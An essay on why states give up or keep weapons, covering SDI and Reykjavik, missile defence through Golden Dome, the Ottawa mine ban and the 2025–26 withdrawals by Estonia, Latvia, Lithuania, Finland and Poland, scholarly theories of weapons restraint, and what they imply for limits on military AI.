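The State Department asked a group of physicists whether SDI weapons could attack targets on the ground. They advised in March 1986 that such attacks were possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan used their reasoning with Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit that October, saying that SDI was not meant for attacking the ground and that nothing did this faster or more reliably than a ballistic missile. He was telling a rival that the United States had no use for SDI in that role because it already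 had something better. This did not reassure Gorbachev, who had written to Reagan in 1985 that countries judge a weapon "by its capabilities" and not by public statements about its mission.

The Reykjavik meeting failed because Gorbachev would agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons only as part of a package with strict limits on SDI. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package had "as its focus killing" the programme. But Gorbachev already had doubts about his position. In March he had asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Politburo notes in the National Security Archive show that two weeks after Reykjavik he had largely accepted Reagan's terms for further SDI research.

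Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the armed forces and the defence industry for ways to counter an American defence. In July 1987 they proposed missiles that could get past it and weapons that could attack its satellites. Most of these used proven technology and were relatively cheap, and the Soviet Union would need them only if the United States built a defence. Podvig thinks the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions. Meanwhile, the leaders lost interest in matching SDI. In May 1987 a giant test craft for a space laser failed to reach orbit (because of a software error, Podvig says), and by September work on its successor had stopped.

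On 26 February 1987, before those plans were ready, the Politburo opened the way to a missile treaty by agreeing to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. Two weeks earlier, at a forum in Moscow, Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had recommended dropping the link. Time's *Of Arms and Reforms* describes him as deeply sceptical about SDI but opposed to making an arms agreement depend on its abandonment. In Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel, who helped organise the forum, credits Sakharov with helping to separate the two issues. Westwick calls the story that Sakharov dispelled the fear of SDI "mythology", because Soviet opposition to the programme lasted for at least two more years.

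The most direct evidence is a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote the day before the Politburo met. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that the memorandum's main argument was about American politics rather than SDI. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that Moscow needed a bold offer to get any agreement before he left office. He added that a new initiative would distract Europeans from the resumption of Soviet nuclear tests. Gorbachev and his foreign minister repeated much of this to the Politburo.

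So politics seems to explain when Gorbachev gave way. The scientists probably made it easier, because Yakovlev could treat the concession as harmless only if SDI would not soon make Soviet missiles useless. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), who were Velikhov's friends and partners, go further in *An appreciation* and call him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's arms reductions.

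Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in Washington in December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. When Reagan said he still intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work," but said to go ahead. Soviet diplomats went on linking SDI to cuts in long-range weapons until 1989.

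Gorbachev's conclusion was much easier to accept than the one McNamara had wanted from Kosygin, because a government gives up little by deciding that its rival's weapon won't work. SDI never produced a working shield, but the American government did not renounce the idea.

### What revived the demand

After the Cold War the likely attacker changed. Garwin and Bethe had assumed an enemy that could afford to answer every interceptor with more warheads, but North Korea, which fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, had very few missiles. Members of Congress had already been demanding a national defence for years. The system that President Bill Clinton's administration was developing would in theory stop an attack by a "rogue state" with as few as four or five warheads or as many as a few tens (Garwin 2000). The United States might well be willing to spend eight dollars for every dollar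 North Korea spent. Garwin still opposed the system, but its supporters no longer had to claim that it could stop a Russian attack.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, after the six months' notice that the treaty required. The United States began to install interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. In February of that year Russia tested a gliding warhead and presented it as part of its answer to the American plans. According to Podvig, Soviet designers had started work on it in 1987 as a way to evade SDI.

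In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from Russia and China as well as smaller powers. It is to include interceptors in space. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready before his term ends in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system that could stop only one or two North Korean missiles.

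Some of the renewed interest has a technical basis. Cheaper rockets had made the budget office's cost estimates more than a third lower than they would have been at older launch prices. That helps the defender meet Nitze's test, though perhaps not by enough. Russia and China have also built new kinds of missile that worry American planners, some of them designed to get past American defences. Trump first used the name Iron Dome for America, after Israel's successful system against short-range rockets, which are far slower and easier to hit than intercontinental missiles.

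The political appeal of missile defence has changed less since 1967. A president who follows Garwin and Bethe's advice has to tell voters he is deliberately leaving them undefended, and Johnson was unwilling to do that even with McNamara's help. China and Russia have responded much as the physicists would have predicted. In a joint statement in May 2025 they called the project deeply destabilising, and both are still adding to the weapons it would have to stop.

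## Anti-personnel mines: the case against their usefulness, the ban and the withdrawals, 1996–2026

The ABM Treaty ended when the United States decided that it faced a new kind of enemy. Five European countries have left the ban on anti-personnel mines since December 2025 because they fear Russia. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which need much more weight to set them off. Campaigners wanted to get rid of anti-personnel mines mainly because the mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. But they also argued that the mines had little military value, and experienced officers had helped to write that argument.

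### The Red Cross study

In January 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked military experts about mines. They agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and they blamed irregular forces for most of the harm to civilians. The ICRC still came out in favour of a total ban the next month. When governments met in 1995 to tighten the existing rules, most did not want to give up mines, usually because their defence ministries objected. The ministries rarely offered evidence, and the ICRC could find no published study of what anti-personnel mines had achieved in war, so it commissioned one.

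Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, wrote most of the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). He had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher, then the UN's senior adviser on mine clearance. He had no access to classified material. The historian Geoffrey Best searched the major military libraries for the study and found that analysts had hardly discussed anti-personnel mines, so for recent wars Blagden relied heavily on his own visits and officers who had served in them.

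He examined 26 conflicts since 1940, from the desert campaigns of the Second World War to a month-long border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. He wanted to know whether armies had marked and mapped their minefields, as their own manuals required, and whether the mines had served a military purpose. He judged their effectiveness without a formal measure, by looking at whether minefields had stopped or seriously delayed an enemy, whether they had affected the result of the war, and what disadvantages they had for the army that laid them.

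Blagden concluded that anti-personnel mines had usually had "little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities", and he found no case in which they had played a major part in deciding one. Guerrillas in Rhodesia needed only shovels and about two hours to cross a belt of mines 25 metres wide. The army widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but the guerrillas still got through. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines of all kinds in Kuwait. An American division expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two. In Korea and in the war between Iran and Iraq, attacking infantry crossed the minefields and accepted the losses.

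Mines also harmed the armies that used them. *Do anti personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, by the ICRC officials Tollefsen and Evans (2025), describes an 11-kilometre minefield that Australian forces laid in southern Vietnam and later had to remove. It killed 55 Australian soldiers and caused about a tenth of Australia's casualties in the war. In 1988 South African engineers talked their commanders out of laying a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia by pointing out that it would take months to lay, that troops could not keep all of it under observation and fire, and that an enemy could get round it in about half an hour.

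According to Blagden, mines worked best against people with little training or equipment, usually civilians. One community of about 10,000 people in Mozambique stayed away from its village for four years because of a rumour that it was full of mines. A clearance team found four mines there in three months. The study therefore gave professional armies a reason to give up mines, but gave none to a warlord who wanted to empty a district.

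Eight officers from eight countries, including Blagden, met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously agreed on the conclusions. By August 1997 the ICRC had endorsements from 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries, all speaking for themselves, not their governments. They included Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War, and twelve officers from Peru. None was from the United States, Russia or China, or from any of the five countries that have now left the treaty.

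The study's main weakness is its demanding test. Few weapons decide a war on their own, and the experts of 1994 had not said that mines did. A minefield that delays an attack for two hours might save a company of soldiers and never appear in a history of the campaign. Blagden's reliance on public sources made him especially likely to miss such effects. The ICRC asked readers for evidence that contradicted the study and printed a complaint from Australia's defence minister, who said his country's forces had carefully recorded their minefields in Vietnam.

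Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, looked more closely at these smaller effects for Canada's defence department, which wanted to know what its army had lost by giving up the weapon and whether it needed a replacement. They agreed with Blagden that mines did not win wars and that a determined enemy could cross minefields. They also thought a combination of other weapons, such as artillery and machine guns, could do the same work at least as efficiently. But they found that mines had made movement difficult for small units and affected the pace of operations. In Vietnam, mines and booby traps caused up to 11 per cent of American deaths in action, compared with less than 4 per cent in the Second World War and Korea. They added that the fear mines cause is hard to record in statistics.

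The two studies are compatible, because mines can slow a platoon without changing who wins the war. The value of that delay depends on the country, and is greatest for a small one with little room to retreat.

### The Ottawa Convention

The talks on tightening the old rules needed agreement from every participant, including the countries that used mines most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which entered into force in March 1999. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

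Supporters of the ban could use the ICRC's study to answer defence ministries that called mines indispensable. The ICRC also took its case directly to soldiers, bringing military and strategic analysts from 14 countries to Manila in July 1997. Most of them signed a declaration that repeated many of the study's conclusions and urged Asian governments to join the treaty talks.

The study probably mattered less than the suffering of mine victims and the campaign on their behalf. The ICRC had called for a ban two years before it published the study, and Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had already renounced the mines or suspended their use. In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, describing the coming treaty as "to a considerable extent a result of their important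 work". Even the officers who endorsed the study called for a ban on the grounds that the mines' harm to people far outweighed their limited military value. Limited value alone rarely leads to a treaty, and armies keep plenty of equipment that is only marginally useful. As with rainmaking in the 1970s, doubts about the weapon's usefulness made it harder for armed forces to resist a demand for a ban that had arisen for other reasons.

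They did not persuade the largest military powers. President Bill Clinton supported a ban early on, but the United States stayed out, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The US Army also claimed that mines let a smaller force do more. Russia has the world's largest stockpile, a long, open western frontier and a military doctrine that relies on minefields to wear attackers down. China, like Russia, kept its traditional doctrine and existing types of mine, which Blagden attributed partly to the cost of changing them. A retired Chinese colonel at the Manila meeting did not sign the declaration. He was one of two participants who preferred to restrict mines step by step, according to each country's circumstances.

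Finland was unconvinced too. In 1995 its defence ministry called anti-personnel mines an essential defence against invasion. Blagden replied that the only plausible invader would come from the east in armoured vehicles, with some of the best equipment available for breaching minefields. The Baltic states joined the treaty between 2003 and 2005, but Finland did not join until 2012, and Poland joined soon afterwards.

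Ten officers from eight countries, including two Ukrainians and an American, reviewed the study in Nairobi in late 2004, during the treaty's first review conference. According to the ICRC, they reaffirmed the study's conclusions and said anti-personnel mines were as obsolete as "the sword, the pike and the horse". They accepted that mines still had a role but said other weapons could fill it. They noted that no member government seemed to be giving priority to developing a substitute, and took this as evidence that armies no longer needed one. But governments that did not expect a major land war would not have hurried to develop one either.

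The treaty had large practical effects. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Even the United States used the mines only once in the years that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002.

### Five countries leave

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the countries on Russia's border began to reconsider the ban. In January 2024 Leo Kunnas, a member of the Estonian parliament, said that his country might use anti-personnel mines to help secure its border. He later argued that the new border defences would be of doubtful value without them, according to Baltic Sentinel's *U.S. Initiative Brings Landmine Issue Back to Focus in Estonia*. *Defence of Baltic States, Poland Runs into Ottawa Treaty on Mines* (2024), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, said that the Baltic states might have to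 leave the Ottawa Treaty because they had so little territory to fall back on. It considered leaving a last resort for Poland, which had other ways to strike at an attacker.

Estonia's military commander, Major General Andrus Merilo, disagreed. In December 2024 he told the parliament's defence committee that Estonia did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself. His headquarters had studied the question with outside experts and found several alternatives it had not considered at first. According to ERR News' *EDF commander*, Merilo said that modern systems could match or exceed the effect of "these old-school passive anti-personnel mines", and that the mines were not really cheap, because somebody would eventually have to clear them. He wanted Estonia to remain free to leave the treaty if circumstances changed. Latvia's commander had also played down the need for mines in January 2024.

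Three months later, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) gives their reasons. The threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", and leaving would show that the four countries would do whatever was needed to defend themselves. The ministers did not claim that anti-personnel mines had proved more effective than people had thought.

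On the same day, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that his commander's assessment still stood. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommend withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes him as saying that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, and that the region should act together. In April he told LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, that leaving the convention was "a deterrence message" and an option for the future. Within days of the announcement, campaigners for the ban complained that Estonia was ignoring its own military advice (ICBL, 2025).

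Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the United Nations. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The Baltic states therefore left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The treaty still has 162 members.

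The five governments differ in what they want from withdrawal. Finland intends to bring the mines back into service, and the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* cites an assessment of the country's defence needs. Lithuania planned to start production with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and Poland also plans to produce mines. Estonia left the convention without saying that it wanted any.

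### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005, and under the treaty's terms a country at war cannot leave until the war ends. Two ICRC lawyers, Droege and Brehm (2025), explain in *Anti personnel mines the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war* that the drafters intended this, since the ban was a response to what mines had done in wars. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its present situation when it joined. The other members rejected this in December because, they said, the treaty does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently delivered by drone.

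The wartime rule was meant to hold countries to their promise during a war, but it seems to have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave before they were at war themselves, without waiting to find out whether they needed the mines. In a June 2026 brief published by ICDS, a defence research centre in Tallinn, its research interns Théa Delval and Luca Rogers argue that Ukraine's legal trouble helps to explain why the other five left while they still could.

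American policy has changed several times. In January 2020 the first Trump administration loosened the rules on using mines, and the Pentagon said that the old policy could put its forces at "a severe disadvantage". *Undermining past efforts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020) examines whether using mines under the looser rules would be legal. President Joe Biden tightened the rules in 2022, then agreed in late 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's policy. Abramson reports that the new approach has no geographic limits and lets senior commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which should destroy or disable themselves after a set time. The Ottawa Convention bans these too, and the ICRC says that there are always some that fail to deactivate, probably more often in battle than in tests.

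American forces had gained almost no experience with the mines since 2002, so these changes probably had more to do with who was president than with new findings about the weapon.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Delval and Rogers write that the war demonstrates the mines' "continuing military utility". Their main example is the line of defences that the Russian general Sergei Surovikin ordered after Ukraine's successful offensives of 2022. The line was more than 800 kilometres long and combined dense minefields with trenches and other obstacles. It slowed and exhausted Ukrainian units in the summer of 2023 and played a significant part in blunting their counter-offensive. Ukraine has also used mines, on a smaller scale, and has tried to place them where it expects Russian troops to advance.

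This is good evidence that minefields still matter, but much weaker evidence about the usefulness of anti-personnel mines, the weapon that the treaty bans. The ICDS brief states that its discussion of tactics covers landmines in general, including anti-vehicle mines, which treaty members may use. Nobody disputes that the Russian line worked, but the brief does not try to estimate how well it would have worked with anti-vehicle mines alone.

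Tollefsen and Evans had made the opposite case seven months earlier. They argued that an army can now use drones and other sensors to watch ground it once had to mine, and precision weapons to hit anyone who tries to cross. Attackers can also clear mines faster than before. They cited Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war, which they said contained no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had given either side a measurable advantage.

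They also noted that such reports rarely separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines. This weakens their own argument, as well as that of Delval and Rogers, because reports that combine the two cannot show that anti-personnel mines achieved little. Their point about cost is even weaker. They compared the price of an artillery shell that scatters mines, about $13,500 in today's money, with that of a commercial surveillance system, about $2,000, while admitting that the two are not directly comparable. The simplest mines cost about $3 each in the 1990s.

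New technology may replace mines, but it may also make them more useful. The ICRC's study found that long minefields failed largely because troops could not watch them and fire on people crossing them. Cheap drones make watching much easier and can also lay mines. Merilo may still be right that Estonia has better options, since he was comparing mines with everything else his forces could buy. But his assessment applies to one army, and it could change if that army ran short of drones or shells.

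### What changed

New evidence does not explain Estonia's decision. Merilo gave his assessment more than a year after Russia's minefields had held up the Ukrainian counter-offensive, so he could already take that example into account. The minister who then recommended leaving the treaty did not dispute his conclusion. Nor had mines become less harmful. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and at least 84 per cent of them were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

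The threat had clearly changed, and so had the consequences of being wrong about anti-personnel mines. If the ICRC's officers had underestimated them, the mistake would do Austria very little harm but might do Estonia a great deal. A government that fears invasion may want a weapon even if it probably won't help much.

As a result, governments also began to ask for a different kind of proof. In the 1990s supporters of the ban had pressed armies to show that mines were valuable enough to justify the harm they did, and the armies could not. By 2025 ministers asked only whether their forces might one day want the option. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, welcomed the vote to leave because it gave the armed forces more freedom to choose their weapons (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna leaving Ottawa Convention Estonia prepared use all necessary means*).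 Evidence that a weapon has limited value can't defeat this reasoning, because the weapon might still be useful in some circumstances.

The ministers also hoped that leaving the treaty would itself warn Russia and show that the region was united. Blagden, who had studied military utility, had not tried to measure this strategic benefit. Nobody has shown that leaving deterred Russia from anything, and Estonia's warning was a little odd because its minister was also saying that the army did not plan to use the mines.

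Finland's defence ministry, by contrast, considered the mines useful in 1995. Finland now plans to have them again, and was reportedly planning to start making them in autumn 2026, so the treaty may have restrained it for a time without ever persuading its military that they weren't useful. Estonia is also moving beyond a symbolic withdrawal. Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines* reports that the Estonian parliament's defence committee proposed in 2026 to repeal the law against transferring anti-personnel mines.

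## What scholars say made states give weapons up

Estonia left the mine ban although its commander saw no need for mines, and Finland had joined it although its defence ministry had called them essential. Usefulness alone does not explain either decision. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about why states give weapons up. Some think states give up weapons they do not need. Others think taboos matter more, or that experts change leaders' minds about which weapons are useful.

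### Weapons that states can do without

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the legal scholar Sean Watts argues that whether states give up a weapon depends mainly on how useful it is. In his view, states have seldom agreed to give up "a truly effective weapon". His best evidence is a comparison between fire and gas. Both can reach soldiers in bunkers and cause terrible suffering, but gas is slower, costs more and can blow back onto the army that releases it. States banned gas completely, while long campaigns against flame weapons won only limits on using them near civilians.

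If states give up weapons because the weapons are of little use, we would expect them to drop a weapon after disappointing trials whether or not anyone protests, keep a horrible weapon that works, and want a weapon back once it seems useful again. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, finds that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Low utility explains timing less well, such as why Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 and not earlier.

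### Taboos and identity

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that a lack of military usefulness cannot explain why armies avoid gas, because soldiers never agreed that it was useless. In the Second World War, Japanese troops on the Pacific islands fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. The Americans still did not use it, and Price and Tannenwald see no threat of Japanese retaliation that could have deterred them.

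Historians usually give three reasons why armies did not fight with gas in the Second World War: each side feared retaliation, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of readiness itself needs explaining. They think the stigma against gas had kept it from becoming a standard weapon. An army that never trains with a weapon will probably find it of little use, so a low estimate of its usefulness may result from the taboo.

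In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) makes a similar case about nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use them in the first years after 1945, when no one could retaliate with nuclear weapons, or in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. She argues that people had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that avoiding them had become part of being a "civilized" state. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology. Few people in such countries think that way now. Tannenwald argues that any explanation of the pattern must include the taboo, but she does not claim that it explains most of the restraint.

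The 1969 review of biological weapons contains a good example of a norm lowering a weapon's utility. Officials rated incapacitants as less useful because most countries would consider their first use illegal, so their military assessment depended on a legal rule.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, suggests that negotiating humanitarian limits on a weapon can lower its perceived strategic value. It gives the example of mines, which armies once thought indispensable. Five countries have since left the mine ban, so the effect can wear off.

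A taboo does not have to reflect how bad a weapon is. In Duck of Minerva's *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013), Price writes that he doubts death by gas is worse than death by other weapons. He still wants to uphold the taboo on gas, although he thinks it has helped make other weapons seem normal.

If taboos make states give weapons up, states would hold back even when a weapon would help them and the enemy could not retaliate. They would also treat small and large versions alike, as they do with nuclear weapons. If states give weapons up because they are of little use, they would give up only the versions that did not help.

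This explanation is mainly about why states do not use weapons, but a state can refuse to use a weapon without giving it up. The nuclear powers, for example, have kept thousands of warheads. The explanation is also hard to test, because if norms shape judgements of usefulness, a scholar can treat almost any general's doubts about a weapon's usefulness as evidence of a taboo. Tannenwald accepts that the causes of "nonevents" are notoriously hard to establish.

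Japan's neglect of guns shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. The CNAS study describes how the Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603, brought gunsmiths under its control and ordered so few guns that some gunsmiths turned to making swords. By the eighteenth century it was buying a few hundred small guns every other year, in a country with about half a million samurai. Samurai culture treated the sword as the warrior's soul, which suggests that identity mattered. But the government had also ended the civil wars in which Japanese armies had used guns, so it needed them less. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within decades.

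### Experts

Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that organised groups of experts had made nuclear arms control possible. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories to judge how useful a missile defence would be in one. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a fairly small group of American scientists and strategists developed the idea that rivals could be safer if they limited their weapons together. Members of the group took the idea into the American government and discussed it with Soviet scientists, and it became the basis of the 1972 ABM Treaty.

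On this view, two governments with similar weapons can reach opposite conclusions because they listen to different people. This is roughly what happened with germ weapons, when Nixon's science advisers were sceptical of them and Brezhnev's adviser Yuri Ovchinnikov favoured them. If this is right, a government's policy should also change when experts gain or lose access to its leaders, as Yevgeny Velikhov's group gained it under Gorbachev.

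However, leaders choose their experts. A president who already wants to cancel a weapon can find a scientist to tell him that it won't work. Experts also disagree, as Parnas and McCarthy did about missile defence software, and knowing that experts matter does not help predict which of them will win.

### The earlier cases compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation fits the cases.

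| Case | Low utility | Taboo or identity | Organised experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons, 1950s | Good fit: trials disappointed both superpowers | Poor: little moral debate | Partial: specialists ran the trials |
| Weather modification, 1970s | Good: the armed forces gave up little | Partial: senators feared environmental harm | Partial: officials commissioned studies |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Good on the choice of weapon, poor on timing | Partial: protests led to the review | Good: science advisers made the case |
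| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | Poor: the programme grew despite doubts | Poor: Moscow broke the treaty it signed | Good: experts argued for the weapons |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Partial: Moscow also wanted to stop an American system | Poor: Kosygin thought defence was moral | Good: scientists had talked for years |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Partial: officers doubted the mines' value | Good: civilian suffering drove the campaign | Partial: officers supported the Red Cross study |
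| Estonia leaves the mine ban, 2025 | Poor: the army did not want mines | Poor: the norm did not hold | Poor: ministers set aside their commander's advice |

The explanation that states give up weapons of little military use best fits the American decisions of the Cold War, when the armed forces preferred other weapons. The Soviet case is harder to explain this way, unless Soviet generals had a use for germ weapons that historians have not found.

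Estonia's decision fits none of the three well, because ministers were acting out of fear of Russia and in response to what their neighbours were doing. Nearly all the other members have stayed, which a defender of the taboo could cite as support, but most of them do not border Russia. A taboo that states abandon when they feel threatened is weaker than the one Tannenwald describes.

### Lists of conditions

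Lawyers and arms control analysts have listed conditions that affect whether a ban is likely to succeed, and Watts gives six. Weapons are harder to regulate if they are effective, if armies have already deployed them widely, or if they threaten the existing balance of power. They are easier to regulate if they are notorious or cause wounds that army doctors cannot easily treat. Attempts to regulate new weapons have had mixed results.

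The CNAS study summarises eight conditions listed by Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, does not work well, or does a job that other weapons can do. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier rules cover similar weapons, if the public cares, and if enough of the states that matter will join. Crootof's later article, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), merges her list with Watts's into twelve conditions. One of the conditions added to her list is that other states must be able to identify violations.

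Both scholars give great weight to a weapon's effectiveness, but estimates of it can differ a lot. Watts thinks gas never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, so the ban on it supports his theory. Scharre and Lamberth disagree, so they count the ban as a partial exception. Watts describes mines as an effective weapon that patient campaigning made it possible to ban, whereas the Red Cross said mines had achieved little. All of them made these judgements already knowing how the bans had turned out, which makes it easy to decide that a weapon states gave up cannot have been very useful.

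Scharre and Lamberth reduce the conditions to two questions. The first is whether states want a limit, which involves weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness. By horribleness they mean the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians, and the risk that it will start an arms race or upset the political order. The second is whether a limit is feasible. States need a clear rule they can obey, some way to check on one another, and ideally only a few countries that have to agree.

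The scholars compare examples rather than offer a formula for weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness. A bullet that leaves glass in the body is horrible and doesn't help win battles, so states ban it. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible, but their owners think them too valuable to give up. States can also want a limit and still fail to keep it. British and German restraint over bombing cities in the Second World War collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated against Berlin.

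Lamberth and Scharre emphasize reciprocity, and cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons looks like an exception, but Morrow was studying conduct during wars, and a government in peacetime can more easily give up a weapon it has no plans to use.

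### What the lists imply for AI

In 2015 Crootof applied her conditions to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. She thought only one condition, the public campaign against "killer robots", favoured a ban. Armies already had such weapons and valued them for tasks that require reacting faster than a human can.

Scharre and Lamberth are a little more hopeful about limits on particular military uses of AI. On the question of value, they worry most that armed forces see AI as "game-changing". A government that believes this may refuse any limit, even if the belief is exaggerated. It may not learn a system's real value, or how much harm the system can do, until its forces have come to depend on it.

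Checking compliance would also be difficult. A missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that other countries can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, instead of only those that choose their own targets, or agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. They could also restrict the specialised chips that AI needs, as long as only a few companies and countries can make them. Rules about drones and ships would not cover AI that attacks computer networks. For that, governments would have to rely on inspections or chip controls.

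### Bans before anyone has used the weapon

Governments sometimes ban a weapon before anyone has used it much in war. A utility argument then has to rely on predictions.

In 1868 Russia called a conference in St Petersburg about bullets that exploded on impact. Designers intended the early ones to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 there was a version that also exploded inside a human body. Russia offered to give them up if others did, possibly to stop its rivals from adopting them. Nineteen states agreed. Britain thought such bullets might be useful and insisted that the ban apply only between signatories, all of them European. This left it free to use them in colonial wars.

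In the 1890s the British made a bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, that expanded in the body without exploding, so the 1868 ban on exploding bullets did not cover it. Other governments banned it at the Hague conference of 1899, partly because it caused wounds similar to those from exploding bullets and partly because the ban would mainly hurt Britain. The British delegate defended it as necessary against "savages", but by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban because refusing was damaging its reputation. Some British officers still wanted the bullet, so its low usefulness cannot fully explain why Britain gave it up.

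The same conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. By the time governments met to renew the ban in 1907, powered aircraft had made bombing look much more promising, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Britain supported it because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. Countries can therefore support banning a weapon because they believe it will be very useful, but these are usually countries that expect it to put them at a disadvantage, and their rivals have a reason to refuse.

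The most successful early ban is the 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since 1986, with help from the Red Cross, which compared the lasers to the gas that blinded soldiers in the First World War. Many governments thought the weapons were science fiction, but they began to take the problem seriously in early 1995, when manufacturers advertised two of them for sale. The United States dropped its opposition and cancelled its own research programme that year.

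Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof disagrees, because armies gave up so little. They could still use lasers to aim weapons and to dazzle an enemy temporarily, and the ban did not cover accidental blindness. The result is morally odd because, as Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out, the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns him to death.

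Crootof also notes that the effects of blinding lasers were predictable. Nobody had used them in battle, but governments knew what a laser does to an eye and could compare the weapon with others they had. Predictability seems to matter more than whether anyone has used a weapon. Governments have much less basis for predicting the effects of an AI system whose abilities are still changing.

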